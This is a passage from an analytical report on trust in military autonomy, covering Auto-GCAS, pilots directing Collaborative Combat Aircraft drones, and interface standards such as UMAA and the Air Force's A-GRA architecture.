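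To find out what pilots would tolerate, the engineers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Earlier designs had used height above the ground, but the engineers measured the limit in time. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second, 500 metres above flat ground, has about 23 seconds before impact in a 5-degree dive, but just over two seconds in a 60-degree dive.

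The result was a "nuisance budget", the interval between the moment when an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance and the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground. Suppose that pilots in a certain kind of dive always pull up at least 1.5 seconds before that last moment. A system that acted three seconds before it would interrupt pilots who had the dive under control, while one that acted a second before it would interrupt almost nobody and still have a second to spare.

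This rule means that Auto-GCAS largely doesn't need a model of the pilot. The system waits until an alert pilot would already have acted, so it doesn't have to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, confused or looking the wrong way. Auto-GCAS also reverses the usual division of work, because the pilot flies while the system watches for a rare event, a tedious task it performs without lapses in attention.

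### How pilots came to accept it

Pilots put up "fierce resistance" to the system, which was in development by 1983, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a presentation on why people reject useful automation. The developers responded with extensive interviews and surveys, and revised the design repeatedly. Air Combat Command, which oversees the Air Force's fighter units, reports that tests ending in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

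Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with the system. The pilots cared most that it did not intervene unnecessarily. They also valued the reliability they had experienced and the chevrons, which let them anticipate what the system would do. It also helped that pilots already learn the recovery manoeuvre in training. Transparency therefore contributed to their trust, but it came from a couple of moving marks, without any explanation of the calculations.

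Test pilots are not typical users, so researchers also studied pilots in ordinary squadrons. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) examined what led operational fighter pilots to trust the system. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a planned four-year field study of how such pilots' trust developed. In the first year's interviews, Nhut Ho and colleagues found that pilots generally accepted and trusted the system. This was a great change from the early resistance, but the studies cannot separate the effects of the better design, the pilots' own experience and the news that the system had saved people.

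In 2016 the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) recovered the aircraft of an unconscious F-16 pilot, its fourth confirmed save according to Jackman's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (2016). Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16, so it has already saved more people than expected. The Air Force has since added it to the F-35. In 2026 Israel ordered it for its F-16s, under a contract that Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* values at tens of millions of dollars.

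The tally is stronger evidence than most safety statistics because the system acts only when a crash is very close. However, Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots who trusted the system too much might fly more aggressively, perhaps using the chevrons to judge how low they could go. The tally would then include saves from dangers that the pilots would otherwise have avoided, and so overstate the system's benefit. To check, the Air Force would need to compare how pilots flew before and after they got the system.

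Auto-GCAS also has an easier task than most autonomous systems. It only has to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, which the pilot always wants too. A drone that chooses targets or routes has no equally simple rule for when to act.

### Training together

Pilots could learn what Auto-GCAS does from a few demonstrations. More flexible systems behave in more ways, so Zacharias and colleagues want people and machines to practise together, including in situations where the machine performs badly. Part of their evidence is a review of 51 studies of human teams, in which Desmond McEwan and colleagues found that classroom lessons about good teamwork did not improve performance. Interactive workshops, simulations and reviews after a mission all helped to some extent.

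In 2019, Zacharias and colleagues ruled out workshops and reviews for mixed teams because machines could not hold a proper conversation. Language models have removed much of that obstacle. A drone with a language model could take part in a discussion after the mission but, as discussed earlier, its account of its own decisions might be wrong. A recording of what the drone sensed and did would be a useful check on that account.

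Simulation remains the most practical training method. The military can add simulated autonomous systems to its existing exercises, so that people get used to them at a human pace. Developers can also put simulated people into the virtual worlds where they train their software. This is much faster, but the software learns to work with real people only if the simulated ones behave realistically.

Understanding a machine better does not guarantee better results. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, cite an urban search and rescue experiment in which structured joint learning improved people's understanding of their robot partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. One possible reason is that people also need the time and controls to use what they have learned.

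Maathuis and Cools built a computer model of a team whose members learn from each other while planning a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. The person and the software have to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military advantage. The software's authority changes according to this rule:

change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

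At first the team does well, and the software's authority rises gradually. Then trust collapses faster than the oversight process can reduce the software's autonomy, and the team abruptly withdraws its authority. The rule is supposed to reduce autonomy when conditions become uncertain, but with these weights it can hardly do so until trust has fallen, which helps explain the late response. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so authority rises at a rate of 0.18. Even if uncertainty jumped to 1, authority would still rise slightly. The simulation involved no people, so it provides little evidence about real teams, but it illustrates how a reasonable-looking rule for sharing control can react too late.

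Trust also changes during real flying. Wang et al. (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights, made between 2021 and 2023, with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They describe how changes in the underlying factors altered both people's trust and the level of trust they needed before relying on the aircraft. A single training course is therefore unlikely to settle people's trust permanently.

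### Directing drones from a fighter

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a Collaborative Combat Aircraft in flight for the first time. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level tactical instructions to a single Anduril YFQ-44A. The drone's software carried them out, manoeuvring and performing simulated combat tasks. This is close to calling plays, and it fits the 2019 definition of autonomy because the pilot specified what to do and the software worked out how.

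The test had only one drone. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force has not made clear how many a pilot will eventually direct, but that proposals range from three to eight per fighter. As a hypothetical example, if each drone needed a decision from the pilot every two minutes and each decision took 20 seconds, one drone would take up a sixth of the pilot's time and three would take up half. Eight would need 160 seconds of decisions every 120 seconds, on top of flying, so the pilot would have to make faster decisions or far fewer of them.

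Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, said at a conference in December 2026 that operators in general already faced a "massive cognitive load" that overwhelmed their ability to do everything required of them. He warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once the Air Force connects its drones and sensors. He wanted a pilot's decisions to be largely intuitive and compared the ideal interface to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use.

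The comparison is helpful up to a point. A phone is simple partly because it hides nearly everything it does, and a mistake usually does its owner little harm. A pilot who is responsible for a drone's weapons sometimes needs to see what a simple display would hide. Designers will have to choose the few facts that always appear, as the designers of Auto-GCAS did with the chevrons, and the choice will be harder for a drone with many tasks.

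PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which fighter pilots worked with several drones. An unreliable drone demanded more mental effort than the reliable ones, but it did not undermine the pilots' trust in the others. This is encouraging, because pilots who lost trust in the whole group over one bad drone would waste the good ones. Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, said that other studies would need to repeat the result. If all the drones ran the same software, though, a fault in one might be a good reason to distrust the rest.

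### Teammate, animal or subordinate?

Some researchers doubt that "teammate" is the right word for such a machine. A human teammate understands the purpose of the mission, shares the danger and can take responsibility for a mistake. The word may lead people to expect the same of software, which can do none of these things. Defenders of the term can reply that it directs engineers' attention to communication and coordination, which engineers have often neglected.

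Nathan Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes dogs as a better starting point, arguing that people should see themselves as "handlers" of opaque autonomous systems rather than users. A trained dog is capable and usually reliable, but it acts independently and sometimes does the wrong thing. Its handler cannot see how it reaches a decision, but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. On this view, trust comes more from familiarity than from transparency. Wood points out that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about animal behaviour.

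The analogy also makes responsibility clearer, because a handler who lets a dog off the leash in the wrong place is to blame, not the dog. Wood prefers it to the popular image of the centaur, half human and half horse, which stands for people and computers working as one. A centaur has a single will, so the image doesn't fit an autonomous weapon that may do something its operator never intended. Even so, Wood hopes people will eventually see these systems as genuine collaborators.

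Familiarity seems a less reliable guide to machines than to dogs. A dog's character changes slowly, but a software update can change a drone's behaviour overnight, and what the handler has learned about it may then be out of date. Familiarity also develops from frequent events, and most F-16 pilots will never need Auto-GCAS to save them. Everyday flying teaches them little about how it performs in an emergency, so their trust has to rest largely on tests, demonstrations and other people's experience. Wood accepts that familiarity alone does not make behaviour predictable and that handlers also need some technical knowledge.

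*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) starts from military organisation instead. Debates about autonomous weapons often call for "meaningful human control", which Hepworth and colleagues think assumes that a person manages the machine in detail. They propose "meaningful human command", based on the long-standing practice of mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation, the result they want and the risks they will accept, then trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve that result.

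This describes the F-22 test better than the teammate or the dog does. It also suits combat, where an enemy may jam the radio link that detailed control would require. But mission command depends on subordinates who understand the commander's intent, use disciplined initiative and share trust with the commander. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" to whether machines can satisfy several of its principles. Their case rests on doctrine and an imagined operation, and experiments have yet to show that commanders can express their intent clearly enough for a machine.

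Accountability is another difficulty. Lieutenants know that an army can punish them for ignoring the limits in an order, but it can only repair or withdraw a drone. The commander therefore keeps all the responsibility while giving up much of the control, which is a worse position than under mission command with people.

Part of the remedy could come from ordinary military practice. Commanders often ask subordinates to explain a task back in their own words before they set out, which reveals misunderstandings in time to correct them. Before acting, a drone could similarly display the goal, limits and route it has inferred from an order. A pilot could probably check this display for one drone, but a pilot with eight might have to approve most of the displays without reading them.

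## Why build autonomous systems on a common architecture?

The eight drones under one pilot's command may come from several manufacturers and run software from several others, and all of it has to work together. Zacharias and colleagues thought this would be easier if developers shared a common architecture instead of adding to the thousands of one-off designs already produced. They make a good case for shared interfaces but a weaker one for a shared account of how an autonomous system reasons.

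### Two meanings of architecture

The 2019 volume uses "architecture" for two things. A functional framework lists the jobs that every autonomous system has to do, such as sensing, deciding and learning, and shows how information passes between them. A layered pattern divides the hardware and software into parts with defined interfaces, so that engineers can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. A functional framework does not make parts interchangeable, because it doesn't specify the interfaces between them.

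Zacharias and colleagues want a framework to be "end-to-end", covering everything from sensing the world to acting on it. The table below applies their example framework to a hypothetical drone watching a road.

| Function | What the drone does |
|---|---|
| Sensors and databases | Records video and infrared images, and holds a map of the area |
| Fusion | Combines the images with the map |
| Perception and event detection | Detects that a truck has left the road |
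| Situation assessment | Judges that the truck is probably heading for a river crossing |
| Reasoning and decision-making | Decides to follow it |
| Planning | Finds a route that avoids a radar and leaves enough fuel to return |
| Execution | Turns the plan into commands and checks that it is working |
| Effectors | Moves the control surfaces and the camera |

Several other parts support this chain. An interface lets people look into the stages between the sensors and the effectors, a learning function improves those stages with experience, and a knowledge base holds facts about the particular mission. Zacharias and colleagues say they simplified the chain to explain it, and the real functions are probably more interconnected.

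The framework does not require particular methods. The drone could assess the situation with hand-written rules, a neural network, or a Bayesian network, which calculates how likely each situation is from the events the drone has detected. Specialists can therefore improve a method while other engineers work on the overall design, as the 2019 volume recommends.

The framework is less neutral about how a mind is organised. Zacharias and colleagues started from psychologists' models of human thinking because an accurate model of people may help engineers build a machine that performs as well as people do, and may give the machine the cognitive congruence that they recommend for trust. But the example has no function for generating or ranking goals, which people can do and the robot facing the closed door needed to do. Zacharias and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

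### Four layers

The layered pattern has four parts:

- The human-machine interface contains the displays and controls.
- The autonomous system architecture organises functions such as those in the table, ideally in a form that suits aircraft, ships and computer networks alike.
- The computational methods are the algorithms that carry out those functions.
- The hardware and software platforms include the computers, operating systems, sensors and effectors.

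A functional framework therefore occupies one layer of the pattern. Zacharias and colleagues expect this layering to speed up development, because separate teams can work on different layers and test and update each one independently. Teams can also protect some layers more strictly than others.

Speech recognition shows why a layered design could be valuable. Researchers had some success with simple neural networks in the 1990s but lacked the hardware and training methods for larger ones. Better chips, more data and better training methods later made neural networks far more accurate. With a layered design, a company could have put the new networks into an existing product and kept most of the rest.

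Layers are less independent than they look in a diagram. For example, a new graphics processor in the bottom layer turned some simulated wins by Lockheed's dogfighting program into losses.

### From shared ideas to shared parts

The argument for a common architecture has four steps:

1. Different research communities are coming to agree on what an autonomous system has to do.
2. A shared framework would let them exchange ideas and software modules.
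3. Engineers could then reuse a module that had proved itself in one system in another.
4. Systems built to the same standard could work together.

The evidence for the first step is weak. Zacharias and colleagues name six communities: robotics, cybernetics, cognitive psychology, neuroscience and two branches of AI research, which they call "hard" and "soft". They believe these communities are gradually converging, but complain that the six have no common language. They point to a list of about 40 computer models of human thinking that differ in some basic ways, including whether they have separate functions, learn or have a central controller. Nearly everyone agrees that an autonomous system senses, decides and acts, but that is too general to guide much engineering.

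Fortunately, the later steps don't depend much on the first, because companies can agree on the format of a position report without agreeing on how minds work.

The second step combines exchanging ideas, which is easy, with exchanging modules, which is hard. A framework can help people exchange ideas because it gives them names for things and shows a specialist in route planning where their work fits. Exchanging modules requires much more precision. Suppose two teams each build a module for situation assessment. One module produces a list of possible situations with their probabilities, and the other produces a long string of numbers that only its own planner can interpret. Both modules fit the framework, but neither can replace the other. Making them interchangeable requires defining exactly what a situation assessment module sends and receives, which the example framework doesn't do.

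Reuse, the third step, works well in some fields. The 2019 volume gives the example of flight control software, where engineers can keep the same structure for several aircraft with similar aerodynamics and recalculate the settings from each aircraft's physical characteristics. They can do this because the laws of motion determine which settings need to change. Tactics have no equivalent laws. A module that was trained to find vehicles in a desert may fail in a forest, and its developers may not know which settings to change or whether their test results still apply.

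Systems can work together only if their common standard covers everything they need to agree on. The military's earlier standards are the best evidence of whether standards usually do.

### Twenty integrations or nine

The strongest argument for a common standard is that it reduces integration work. Suppose the military has five types of vehicle and four autonomy packages, and wants to run any package on any vehicle. Without a standard, engineers would need a custom integration for each pairing, or 5 × 4 = 20 in total. With a standard, they would need only one adapter for each vehicle and each package, or 5 + 4 = 9.

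*PEO USC Science and Technology Directorate Portfolio and UMAA Overview* (Wilhelm, 2023), a briefing from the US Navy office that develops uncrewed vessels, describes engineers building a separate solution for each combination of vehicle, mission, payload and control station. Five vehicles, four payloads and three control stations make 60 combinations, but with a common architecture they would need only 12 adapters, one for each vehicle, payload and control station. The difference grows as more options are added.

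However, the saving depends on how many combinations the military actually wants:

| What the military wants | Custom integrations | Adapters to a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Any of four packages on any of five vehicles | 20 | 9 |
| The same, with a sixth vehicle | 24 | 10 |
| One package for each of five vehicles, with all four packages in use | 5 | 9 |

In the last case, the standard creates more work than it saves unless the military later wants to change packages, so it is worth adopting only if the military is likely to want other combinations.

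The comparison also assumes that an adapter costs about as much as a custom integration. It may well cost more, because a standard has to allow for features that a particular vehicle and package would never use. Nine adapters are cheaper than 20 integrations only if an adapter costs less than about 2.2 times as much as an integration. Even with the standard, there are still 20 ways to combine the vehicles and packages, and somebody has to test each one that the military intends to use.

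### What earlier standards achieved

The NATO standard STANAG 4586 defines the messages that pass between a drone and its ground control station. A "vehicle specific module" translates between those messages and the drone's own software. According to sUAS News' *DoD wants plug-and-play UAS* (2014), US Army units in the field were flying the Shadow, Hunter and Gray Eagle drones daily with one control system built on the standard.

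Each new drone still needs its own translator. Kutta, a company that sells these translators, says on its page *STANAG 4586 Interoperability* that it has developed more than 30. This is how a standard is supposed to work, since a drone with a translator should be able to work with any control station that follows the standard. But STANAG 4586 had a fairly narrow job. People had already been steering drones from the ground for years, so they had a good idea of what information a drone and its controller needed to exchange.

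The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS) was more ambitious. The Pentagon started it in the late 1990s for ground robots and later extended it to other machines. *The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems, A Set of SAE Interoperability Standards* (English, 2009) lists its aims as fewer isolated systems, faster development through reuse, and robots that could work together. Zacharias and colleagues promised much the same benefits a decade later.

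The JAUS standard defined messages between a robot, its controls and its attachments, but not how to send them. As Machine Design's *Uncle Sam to mobile robot makers* explained, two robots that both complied with it might still be unable to communicate if they used different methods.

*Toward a Common Architecture for the Advanced Explosive Ordnance Disposal Robotic Systems* (2024) describes a later, Navy-sponsored family of bomb-disposal robots that uses JAUS for messages and also has common physical and electrical connections. One programme was in charge of the whole family, so it could settle more of the details that JAUS had left open.

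The Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA) is the closest of these standards to the 2019 proposals because it covers the software on board the vehicle. Seapower's *Navy Requests Information for Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture* reports that the Navy set up a team in 2018 to standardise the autonomy interfaces of its surface and undersea vehicles and avoid having several conflicting systems. Programs on board publish information, such as the vessel's position or fuel level, on a shared channel, and other programs can subscribe to the information they need.

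Wilhelm lists eight groups of interfaces. Some, such as situational awareness and mission management, resemble functions in the 2019 framework. Many of the individual messages are more mundane and concern rudders, anchors, batteries and lights. UMAA also shares a data model with the Navy's separate control system for operators. That model grew out of one for aerial drone control stations, so there has been some reuse between air and sea.

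Wilhelm states in the briefing that UMAA is "NOT 'plug and play'" and that making its services fully interoperable takes further engineering. The standard includes only example software, so companies have to write or adapt their own. UMAA is meant to save money, but MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, calls it both a solution and a challenge because compliance could add substantial costs. MITRE's researchers built a prototype from commercial hardware and open-source software to help companies comply more cheaply.

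These standards support the layered pattern more than the functional framework, because they mostly define what passes between parts and leave developers to decide how a machine makes decisions. None of the three eliminated integration work, but STANAG 4586 let one control station fly several drones, and the bomb-disposal programme built a family of robots around JAUS.

### What a standard can get wrong

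A committee that sets a standard too early has to guess what later machines will need. English wrote in 2009, about ten years after work on JAUS began, that much of the technology for unmanned systems was "not mature enough for standardization". Most development was still happening in laboratories, and industry had not yet settled on good practice. English thought JAUS could avoid becoming obsolete by cataloguing interfaces that were already common and letting the set grow. This approach is sensible, but it leaves the newest functions without a standard interface.

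Frequent revision is another answer, but it makes more work for users. According to Wilhelm, the Navy planned to release new UMAA interfaces every four months in 2021. After version 5.2.1 in April 2022, it moved to a more controlled process, with a "high bar" for changes that would stop existing software from working. In the earlier example, each such change could require reworking all nine adapters.

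A second problem is that an interface may hide information that another module needs. Suppose the perception module on the road-watching drone reports "truck". The planner would act differently if the report also included the module's confidence, which was only 55%, and the alternative, which was a missile launcher. For this reason, Zacharias and colleagues want assessments to include a measure of confidence.

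They also want the assessment module to work backwards. If it classifies a group of vehicles as a probable air defence unit, it should be able to infer that a radar vehicle has not been detected and send the perception module a request to search for one. An interface that only passes detected objects forward would make this impossible. Designers can add confidence levels and requests to the interface, but each addition makes the modules more dependent on each other and so harder to replace.

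A common architecture also means that a flaw in a shared part affects every system that uses it. Imagine a force of 100 drones in which any navigation module has a 4% chance of containing a flaw that an enemy could exploit. If every drone uses the same module, there is a 4% chance that the enemy can disable all 100. If the force is split evenly among four independently developed modules, the expected number of vulnerable drones is still four, as it is with one module, but the chance that all 100 are vulnerable falls to about one in 390,000. Real modules are never fully independent, because developers use the same tools and make similar mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller.

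A common interface makes it easier to keep several versions of a module and switch between them when one fails. But much of the promised saving comes from buying one module and using it everywhere, so the military would have to give up some of that saving to get the full protection. One safety advantage of a single module is that engineers can fix a flaw once for the whole force.

Officials told Congress's auditors that adversaries could also use published interfaces to find weaknesses in a system's cyber defences (GAO, *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, 2025).

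A more basic difficulty with the functional framework is that a learned system may not divide into functions at all. Nobody could have replaced the "situation assessment" in Heron's winning dogfighting program with a better one, because the program had learned everything together. Zacharias and colleagues foresaw this problem, noting that a layer in a neural network may have no defined function until learning stops, if it ever has one. They concede that this is hard to reconcile with their framework.

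Developers could require such a system to produce intermediate results, such as a list of the threats it has detected. People could inspect these results, but requiring them might make the system perform worse, and the network might not base its decisions on them.

The layered pattern works better because engineers can put a standard interface around the whole network. The interface could define, for example, how the network receives the positions of other aircraft and issues commands to its own aircraft. The military could then replace Heron's program with Lockheed's, even though the two work differently inside. However, it could no longer upgrade one function at a time, because changing any part would mean retraining the network.

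A standard interface therefore works best where engineers can specify exactly what must pass through it. The boundary between a vehicle and the software that directs it is a good candidate, because every vehicle has to report its position and fuel and accept commands to move. The boundary between assessing a situation and deciding how to respond is a much poorer candidate.

### What the law requires

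Congress has made open interfaces a legal requirement for weapons in general. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, major weapon programmes that received approval to begin development after 1 January 2019 must use a "modular open system approach". Congress extended the duty to other defence programmes in 2021. As the law stood at the end of 2024, such a system had to have:

- major parts that the military can add, remove or replace during the system's life
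- interfaces that either follow widely supported standards or come with machine-readable definitions and an explanation of what each field means
- checks that the interfaces meet these conditions
- terms that give the government the necessary rights to technical data.

The duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves programmes considerable discretion. Of the 20 programmes GAO examined, 14 reported using the approach to at least some extent. Others mentioned the extra cost and time of the design work. The Pentagon had first encouraged open standards for weapon electronics about 30 years earlier, but progress since had been inconsistent. In 2023 GAO had also found that programmes did not consistently plan to verify that their systems were modular before key points such as the start of production.

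None of the 20 programmes had done a formal cost-benefit analysis, and incentives partly explain why. Operating and maintaining a weapon accounts for about 70% of its lifetime cost, and open interfaces are supposed to save money mainly in those years. But programme officials often focus on buying the weapon quickly and cheaply, so they would pay for the extra design work while someone else got the savings. Without such analyses, the financial case for open systems rests largely on reasoning like the integration arithmetic rather than on measured savings.

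A weapon can have thousands of interfaces, and managing all of them as open standards would be impractical. GAO therefore advises programmes to open only those where parts are likely to change, fail or need to work with other systems. The software that directs an uncrewed vehicle is an obvious choice, since it will probably change many times during the vehicle's life.

An open interface lets suppliers compete, but there may still be few of them. GAO compares open systems to household appliances, whose makers compete on price and quality because their products fit any wall socket. The comparison is a little optimistic, since appliance makers have millions of customers, while a company that makes software for a military drone may have one. Landreth makes a similar objection in a review of the 2019 volume, which uses Amazon and Uber as models. Those companies relied on things that already existed,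 such as the postal service and private cars, and the economy has few equivalents for a task like long-range strike.

In December 2025 Congress replaced the requirement that each armed service ensure major system interfaces use commercial or other widely supported standards as far as practicable. The U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to availability of major system interfaces* now requires the interfaces to be adequately defined and to come with the documents another company would need to connect its own parts. The services must still coordinate on standards where practicable. War on the Rocks reports that the act that made this change also strengthened the definition of the modular approach to require non-proprietary, machine-readable interfaces. The House chairman's draft of the next defence bill, *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark*, also has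 a section on modular systems and rights to technical data.

The 2025 change affects the number of adapters engineers must build. If five vehicles and four autonomy packages each have their own well-documented interface, engineers still need 20 adapters, though each should be easier to build. This may be the better choice where the technology is changing quickly, because nobody has to agree on a standard in advance, and software can generate part of an adapter from machine-readable definitions. A service that wants only nine adapters, one for each vehicle and package, still has to choose one standard and persuade its suppliers to use it, as the Air Force is trying to do for its drone wingmen with the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture.

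## What has the shared architecture for drone wingmen shown?

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is the main current test of whether autonomous systems should share an architecture. The US government owns it, and every company that supplies mission software for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) must comply with it. Since February 2026, rival companies' software has controlled the same aircraft through A-GRA, and six companies now compete to supply that software. The Air Force has published very little evidence on whether A-GRA makes the drones more proficient, trusted or safe.

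### How A-GRA divides the software

A-GRA splits a drone's software in two. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft stable and within its limits, and mission autonomy works out how to carry out orders. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, describes mission autonomy as "essentially the pilot in the seat", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. In a simplified, invented example:

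1. A fighter pilot orders the drone to patrol an area and report enemy aircraft.
2. The mission autonomy chooses a patrol pattern and requests a turn onto a new heading.
3. The flight autonomy keeps the turn within the aircraft's limits and moves the control surfaces.
4. The aircraft reports its position, speed and fuel, and the mission autonomy decides what to do next.

The interface carries commands in one direction and information about the aircraft in the other. According to *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a set of U.S. Air Force slides, the aircraft's maker supplies the flight autonomy and installs the mission autonomy. Another company can write the mission autonomy and, by following the common standard, should not have to start again for each aircraft.

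A consortium that includes the Air Force developed A-GRA. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reports that the consortium also produced a development kit, which companies use to write particular behaviours. Smith (2026), in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*, reports that the Air Force published A-GRA and a companion standard for mission systems in late July 2026.

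### How much of the 2019 framework does it contain?

Zacharias and colleagues proposed a layered pattern with replaceable parts and a functional framework based on models of human thinking. A-GRA closely resembles the layered pattern. The 2025 slides separate flying from carrying out the mission, but they do not divide the mission software into perception, situation assessment, reasoning and learning, so a company could apparently use hand-written rules, a single learned network or a mixture.

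This was probably a sensible choice, since the boundary between a vehicle and the software that directs it is the easier one to standardise. But a standard that covers only that boundary would not let the Air Force combine one company's threat assessment with another's tactics.

One planned addition is closer to the 2019 proposals. FLYING's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* reports that Merlin Labs will contribute "contingency management" to A-GRA, so that aircraft can detect faults, recover from them and adapt when the mission changes. The 2019 volume described this kind of self-monitoring as a minimum condition for trust.

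The two projects also had different purposes. The 2019 framework was meant to help researchers build machines that think well. A-GRA is mainly meant to avoid "vendor lock", in which only the original supplier can change a system, so the military has to accept that supplier's price and schedule.

### Buying the pilot separately

The Air Force calls its approach to avoiding vendor lock "mission autonomy sold separately". In *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* (Taylor, 2025), Colonel John Dayton explains that clear interfaces let the service develop the software apart from the aircraft and keep suppliers competing throughout the programme.

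The contracts of 17 June 2026 put this into practice. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* reports that General Atomics and Anduril won contracts to build the aircraft, of which the Air Force wants more than 150 by the end of the decade. Separately, six companies joined a pool of mission software suppliers: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI.

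Three of the six companies, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, received money for the first of two six-month competitions. The Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027, but for six years it can buy licences from any company in the pool.

The late entry of Anduril's mission software, Lattice, is good evidence that the competition is open. In February 2026 the Air Force was not considering Lattice for the first batch of drones, and Anduril was paying for its development. Four months later Lattice had one of the three funded places. A late entrant would have found it much harder to get in under an ordinary contract covering both the aircraft and its software.

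However, Anduril's position is also awkward because it builds one of the two aircraft and has to install other companies' software that competes with its own. A public interface makes it harder for Anduril to favour its own software, Lattice, but its engineers still know the aircraft better than a rival's do. The Air Force will need to check that outside companies get equal access and equally prompt help for their software.

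The Air Force pays the full licence fee only if operator feedback and combat performance show that the software meets users' needs. This gives companies a reason to listen to pilots. But pilots may prefer software that feels predictable to software that makes better decisions, so their feedback will be more useful if the Air Force combines it with measured results.

How much integration work A-GRA saves depends on how long the Air Force keeps its options open. Assume, as before, that each aircraft and each software package needs one adapter to the standard:

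| What the Air Force wants | Custom integrations | Adapters to A-GRA |
|---|---|---|
| Six packages on two types of aircraft | 12 | 8 |
| The three funded packages on two types | 6 | 5 |
| Only the primary supplier's package on two types | 2 | 3 |
| Six packages on three types | 18 | 9 |

The saving is small with three packages and two aircraft, and it disappears if the Air Force stays with one supplier. The case for A-GRA therefore depends mostly on later aircraft and later changes of supplier. Both are likely, since the Air Force eventually wants about 1,000 of these drones and Northrop Grumman has already built a third type, the YFQ-48A.

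Nobody outside the programme can yet check whether the approach saves money. Aviation Week reported in June that the costs were classified for now, although an official said each drone would cost less than a third as much as an F-35.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some weapon programmes had started on a rapid path with technology that needed more time, which delayed delivery. The drone programme plans to field a basic version of the software and improve it later. A-GRA makes this plan more reasonable because the Air Force can replace immature software without redesigning the aircraft. However, squadrons may still have to wait for software they can use in combat.

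### The flights of 2026

On 12 February 2026 the Air Force announced that companies had used A-GRA to install Collins's Sidekick software on General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Shield AI's Hivemind on Anduril's YFQ-44A. According to the Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026), both software companies had started semi-autonomous flight testing with their partners. That claim was premature for Shield AI, which had not yet flown with Anduril, according to Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy*.

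Sidekick had flown earlier that month. A person at a ground station activated it and sent mission commands, which the aircraft carried out accurately for more than four hours, according to the company's account in The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026).

In the most informative flight, on 24 February, the YFQ-44A took off and flew to a set point, where Hivemind took over and completed a series of tests. Lattice then replaced Hivemind in mid-air and completed the same tests before the aircraft landed, according to Anduril (2026). Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) adds that Hivemind's tests included responding to changes in the mission and some initial operational behaviours.

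The Air Force then began moving the drones from test crews to the people who might fight with them. By mid-April, Jensen's unit had flown the YFQ-44A in a series of sorties from Edwards Air Force Base to work out procedures, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The aircraft flew alongside crewed fighters in a later exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, according to AIN's *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials* (2026).

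Both types have also fired a missile at a digital target, the YFQ-44A in July and the YFQ-42A in November. Air Force Materiel Command emphasises that people oversaw the weapon release in the July test. These shots mainly tested whether the aircraft could carry and launch a weapon, so they add little evidence about A-GRA.

Flying in formation is a better test of mission software, because each aircraft has to take account of the others. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Hivemind had flown several of the drones together for the first time and carried out tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range.

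In December 2026, four of the drones were taking part in their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*. The Air Force planned to fly both types that month in Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. The exercise should be a much harder test of how they work with crewed aircraft, but a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Air Force would release only "limited details" afterwards and would not discuss the outcomes it wanted (*Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026).

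### How portable is the software?

The February flight showed that one aircraft can run two companies' software. The Air Force also wants to move one company's software between aircraft, which is harder to demonstrate because aircraft differ in how they turn, climb and carry sensors.

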